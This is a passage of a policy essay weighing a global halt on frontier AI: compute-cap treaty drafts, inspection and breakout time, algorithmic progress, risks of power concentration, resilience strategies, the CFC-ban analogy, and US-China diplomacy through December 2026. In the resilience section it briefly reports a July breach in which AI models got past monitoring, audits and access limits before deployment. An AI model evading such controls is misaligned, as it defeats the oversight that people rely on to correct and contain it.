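ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, but argues that China's progress depends partly on America's. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and use smuggled chips and stolen secrets. The article estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for another six months, their Chinese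 rivals would wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

That is a good reply to people who say that any slowdown would hand the lead to China, but it is less helpful to supporters of a halt. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies could still catch up in about half a year and then move ahead, probably more slowly because they would have nobody to follow.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, he finds it unclear why the United States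 would still control it. A country that fears losing control of its own AI gains much less from winning the race than the usual comparison with an arms race implies.

### Draft treaties

Several researchers have drafted international agreements that would replace the race with a halt each side can check. The drafts mainly limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate compute before training starts. The chips that supply it are expensive, specialised and physical, so a regulator can count them more easily than it can measure intelligence.

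*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest draft treaties. Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture at the time and later led the campaign group ControlAI. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same upper limit on compute but has much more detailed inspection rules.

| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
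| Prohibited | Systems above 10^24 FLOP | New training runs above 10^24 FLOP |
| Regulated | From 10^21 FLOP | From 10^22 FLOP, with approval and monitoring |
| Verification | States report large groups of chips; outside investigators, on terms still to be negotiated | Registers of chips, inspectors on site, interviews and whistleblowers |
| Enforcement | National laws; reports to the UN Security Council; an agency to be negotiated | Export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the project |
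| End | When an agency has compelling evidence that it can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely | When developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially after decades |

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. By common estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. They set the limit cautiously because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system.

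Beyond halting new training, Miotti's draft prohibits governments and companies from possessing or using systems above the limit, so it would take most of today's leading models out of service. It separately prohibits human-level AI, regardless of how much compute it takes. Scher and colleagues exempt current models, which makes their proposal less disruptive for users and easier for governments to accept.

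Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China would lead an executive council that governs the agreement. Their intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors would have continuous access to the larger sites until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could check a chip's activity from inside it.

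If each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in practice, a group of 16 would reach the monitored level of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and the prohibited level in about two years. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore does not prevent small violations, but it makes large ones slow.

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but say the political will did not exist. They also concede that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI and might expose sensitive information to inspectors.

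Governments could prepare for a halt before they agree that they need one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical equipment for stopping dangerous AI development on demand. Miotti's draft contains a small version of this idea, in which each country would regularly practise stopping a training run and withdrawing access to a dangerous model.

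The off switch is the most promising of these proposals if the situation is an assurance game. A government that doubts the danger could still support it, much as people who don't expect a fire install sprinklers. Inspections would already be running when a crisis came, so each side would have more reason to believe that the other had stopped. However, a rival that prefers to race even if others stop would also prefer not to build the switch.

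### Better algorithms and hidden training

A fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as researchers learn to do more with the same amount. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 1.8 × 10^26 now. To keep capabilities at today's level, regulators would have to lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 5.5 × 10^21, which sixteen H100 chips could reach in four days.

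Miotti proposes that governments review the limit at least once a year, and expects them to lower it. Lowering it could work for a few years but not for decades, because regulators would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check. A halt would slow such research anyway, since developers discover and test many improvements by training large models. But a new algorithm can fit in an email, so inspectors would have to depend on interviews and whistleblowers. The longer a halt lasts, the more it relies on these weaker checks.

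Amodei prefers capability limits to a cap on compute. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a qualified agency to block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. This rule would keep its meaning as algorithms improved, and it targets the danger more directly than a compute cap does. But developers can only measure a model's abilities after at least some of the training, and by then a dangerous system might already exist. A model might also hide what it can do. A government could use both rules, using a compute limit to decide who may begin training and capability tests to decide who may continue.

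Secret training is easier near the limit than far above it. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes, too little to attract much attention. It could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, but a run a thousand times larger would take 32 years. A compute limit can therefore stop large violations much more reliably than small ones. Whether this is enough depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs.

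Experience with weapons treaties is mixed. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States and the Soviet Union did better with their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, so rivals who distrust each other can evidently accept close inspection. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles before the treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it. Training runs are harder to count than missiles, though, because chips that serve customers can be switched within hours to training a forbidden model.

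### Unused chips

Bostrom's worry that AI would leap ahead at the end of a pause applies most clearly to a pause with a fixed date. If governments stop training for two years but companies keep buying chips, doubling their stock each year, the companies will have four times as many chips when the pause ends. If algorithms continue to improve at Epoch's rate, each chip will achieve eight times as much. The first model after the pause could then have 32 times the effective compute of the last one before it, and nobody would have seen the models in between.

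A halt with a safety condition is less exposed to this problem, because it doesn't end until developers show they can build the next systems safely. Regulators could also raise the limit in steps and require a review of each new model. Companies might buy fewer chips if they were not allowed to use them for training.

The more serious danger is that the agreement collapses, or that one country decides to leave it. Specialists in nuclear weapons use the term "breakout time" for the time a country would need, once it decided to build a bomb, to make enough material for one. AI has an equivalent. A country with 100,000 H100s in a monitored building could expel the inspectors and finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months. With 10,000 it would need more than three years, which would give other countries time to respond.

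Supporters of a halt face a difficult trade-off because existing AI services need many chips, and the more of these services people keep, the shorter the breakout time will be. An agreement could spread the chips among many sites and countries, or require hardware that can run AI models but can't easily train large ones. Engineers have not yet developed such hardware to a standard that rival governments would trust.

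### War and the concentration of power

Anyone able to stop AI development everywhere would have a great deal of power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. Amodei's plan is milder than a halt, so the objection applies more strongly to a halt agreement meant to last for decades.

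Barnett and Scher, who support a halt, rate four possible futures for their dangers. "Lock-in" means that bad values or rulers become permanent.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
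| Countries sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgement, not measurements, but they are a useful reminder that the alternatives also concentrate power and may lead to war. A company or government that won a race to superintelligence might have far more power than any inspectorate.

How intrusive enforcement would be depends on what it covers. Inspectors who monitor a few hundred data centres need to know little about ordinary citizens. Restrictions on research are much more worrying, because officials would have to find out what scientists are working on and what they tell each other. Governments could reduce the risk of abuse by limiting the inspectors to large computing sites, giving courts power over them and requiring regular votes to renew their authority. Those limits would also make a long halt easier to evade.

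The low rating for war is based on the assumption that most countries join voluntarily. A halt might require force against a country that refused to join. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. The draft agreement of 2025 likewise allows its members to disrupt development if needed.

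Force has sometimes made the problem worse. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it feared would make material for nuclear weapons. Historians who have studied Iraqi records found that Saddam Hussein responded by starting a larger, secret programme. Attacking a nuclear power could be far worse, so no one could safely force the United States or China to stop. A halt can therefore last only as long as both prefer it to a race. The two countries could put great economic pressure on others without using force, since advanced chips depend on a few suppliers.

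### Whether a halt protects the leading companies

Le Pogam also objects that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut newcomers out. Licensing often shuts newcomers out, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more customers than a small one can.

A halt would stop the leading AI companies from building the better models that their investors are paying for. But if people could keep using existing models, as the 2025 draft proposes, the leaders could go on selling theirs, and the halt would protect them from newcomers for as long as it lasted. A newcomer limited to 10^24 FLOP could not match a model trained with a hundred times as much computation, unless better algorithms let it catch up within the limit.

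Governments could deal with this advantage in other ways, such as regulating prices, as they do for electricity networks, or requiring the leaders to license their models to competitors. Miotti's stricter rule would remove the advantage altogether by taking the largest models out of service, but it would hurt users much more. The objection is a good reason to add such rules, but it does not show that the public would be safer if newcomers were free to build more dangerous systems.

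### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor reject restriction as a general strategy in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. New methods may arrive quickly, but people need much longer to turn them into useful products, and organisations need longer still to change how they work. They think this gives society time to find and correct many problems.

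They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would strengthen defences against hacking, improve surveillance for new diseases, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for preferring this to what they call nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands:

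- The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever more surveillance to enforce the restrictions.
- If everyone depends on a few models, a single flaw or attack could affect everyone at once.
- Restrictions may leave people unprepared. If a dangerous model leaks out despite them, nobody will have built the defences.
- Experts disagree deeply about the danger, so governments should prefer policies that help whoever turns out to be right.

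These arguments are strong when the danger is misuse by criminals, since defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in software. Much of the resilience agenda is worthwhile whether or not there is a halt. Supporters of a halt could use the time it gains to carry out that agenda.

Resilience is a much weaker answer to Russell, because people can only recover from a disaster that leaves them able to act. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the kind of superintelligence he fears is a useful idea, and expect people to keep control with familiar tools such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system can access. The July breach is some evidence against their view. They expect most effects of AI to come as organisations gradually adopt it, but the models involved did their damage before any customer had adopted them, and got past roughly the kind of controls they recommend. Still,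 Hugging Face and OpenAI recovered, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

The disagreement is mainly about the first really serious failure. If that failure is likely to be local, resilience is less burdensome than a halt and less open to abuse, but it can't replace a halt if the failure may be global and permanent.

### The ban on ozone-destroying gases

Russell has compared stopping unsafe AI with the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which first required them to cut CFC production by half. Later amendments ended nearly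 all production by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

| What helped the CFC ban | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Affordable substitutes | Not for general-purpose systems |
| Few producers | Yes, for the most capable models and the chips |
| Visible damage | Only in part |
| Detectable cheating | Less reliably |

The largest difference between CFCs and frontier AI models is that CFCs had good substitutes. Manufacturers could switch to other gases, and many electronics factories found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it could also sell the replacements. Frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the safer designs Russell favours can't yet do the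 same work.

However, countries signed the protocol before good substitutes existed for many uses, which offers supporters of a halt some encouragement. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market. A halt could similarly give companies a reason to invest in AI that they can prove safe. But DuPont's chemists knew fairly well which kinds of molecule to look for, while nobody knows whether anyone can build a safe general-purpose system within a few years.

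A handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the best ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest details. A compute limit is possible only because so few companies are involved. That may change, because China is trying to build a complete chip industry of its own.

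Scientists could measure the ozone hole and show it on a map, and ordinary people understood that it increased the danger of skin cancer. The July breach and the deaths that families have blamed on chatbots are real harms, but they don't measure how close people are to losing control of AI. Governments don't always wait for proof. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved what caused the Antarctic ozone loss, although they had already seen the loss itself.

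Large releases of CFCs leave evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. A secret training run leaves no comparable evidence in the air, so an AI agreement would need more inspectors and more cooperation from the countries they inspect.

The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that governments can shut down a profitable technology worldwide, and can begin before every substitute is ready, but it is weak evidence that they could do this to an industry with much more to lose.

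### Where governments stood in December 2026

No major government had adopted a halt by early December 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House's accord with six companies as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Officials met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. It is to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and aims for an independent board committee to meet by the same date to review compliance.

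These measures could make it easier to stop later, because auditors would learn how to check what the companies are doing. But the accord does not limit compute and has no legal penalties, so it can't restrain a company that prefers to race.

President Trump has ruled out stronger measures. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, although he also called for careful oversight. Some members of Congress want a ban that would go further than Russell's halt. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a September bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department to police the industry.

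Other governments can add pressure but probably can't impose a halt themselves. Several world leaders called for pacing and coordination at the United Nations in September. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said that the situation required practical solutions.

On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House then announced a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance that dialogue. In The Straits Times'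 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described plans to exchange methods for testing models before release and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that this agreement was not in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. It says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks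 and keep AI under human control.

Trump later said that he and Xi both wanted reasonable rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. But on 20 November he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. Someone who believes this has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who does best by racing while the other side stops. Xi's public words fit an assurance game better, but he gave up nothing by saying them, and China is also trying to build stronger models.

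American policy on chips makes a later agreement harder to verify, because it gives China more reason to make its own. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, which China's government opposed. Such controls probably slow Chinese developers for now. However, Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it wanted to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. Trump also acknowledged that China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to supply them. If China succeeds, a halt will depend on counting chips from factories that only the Chinese government can open to inspectors.
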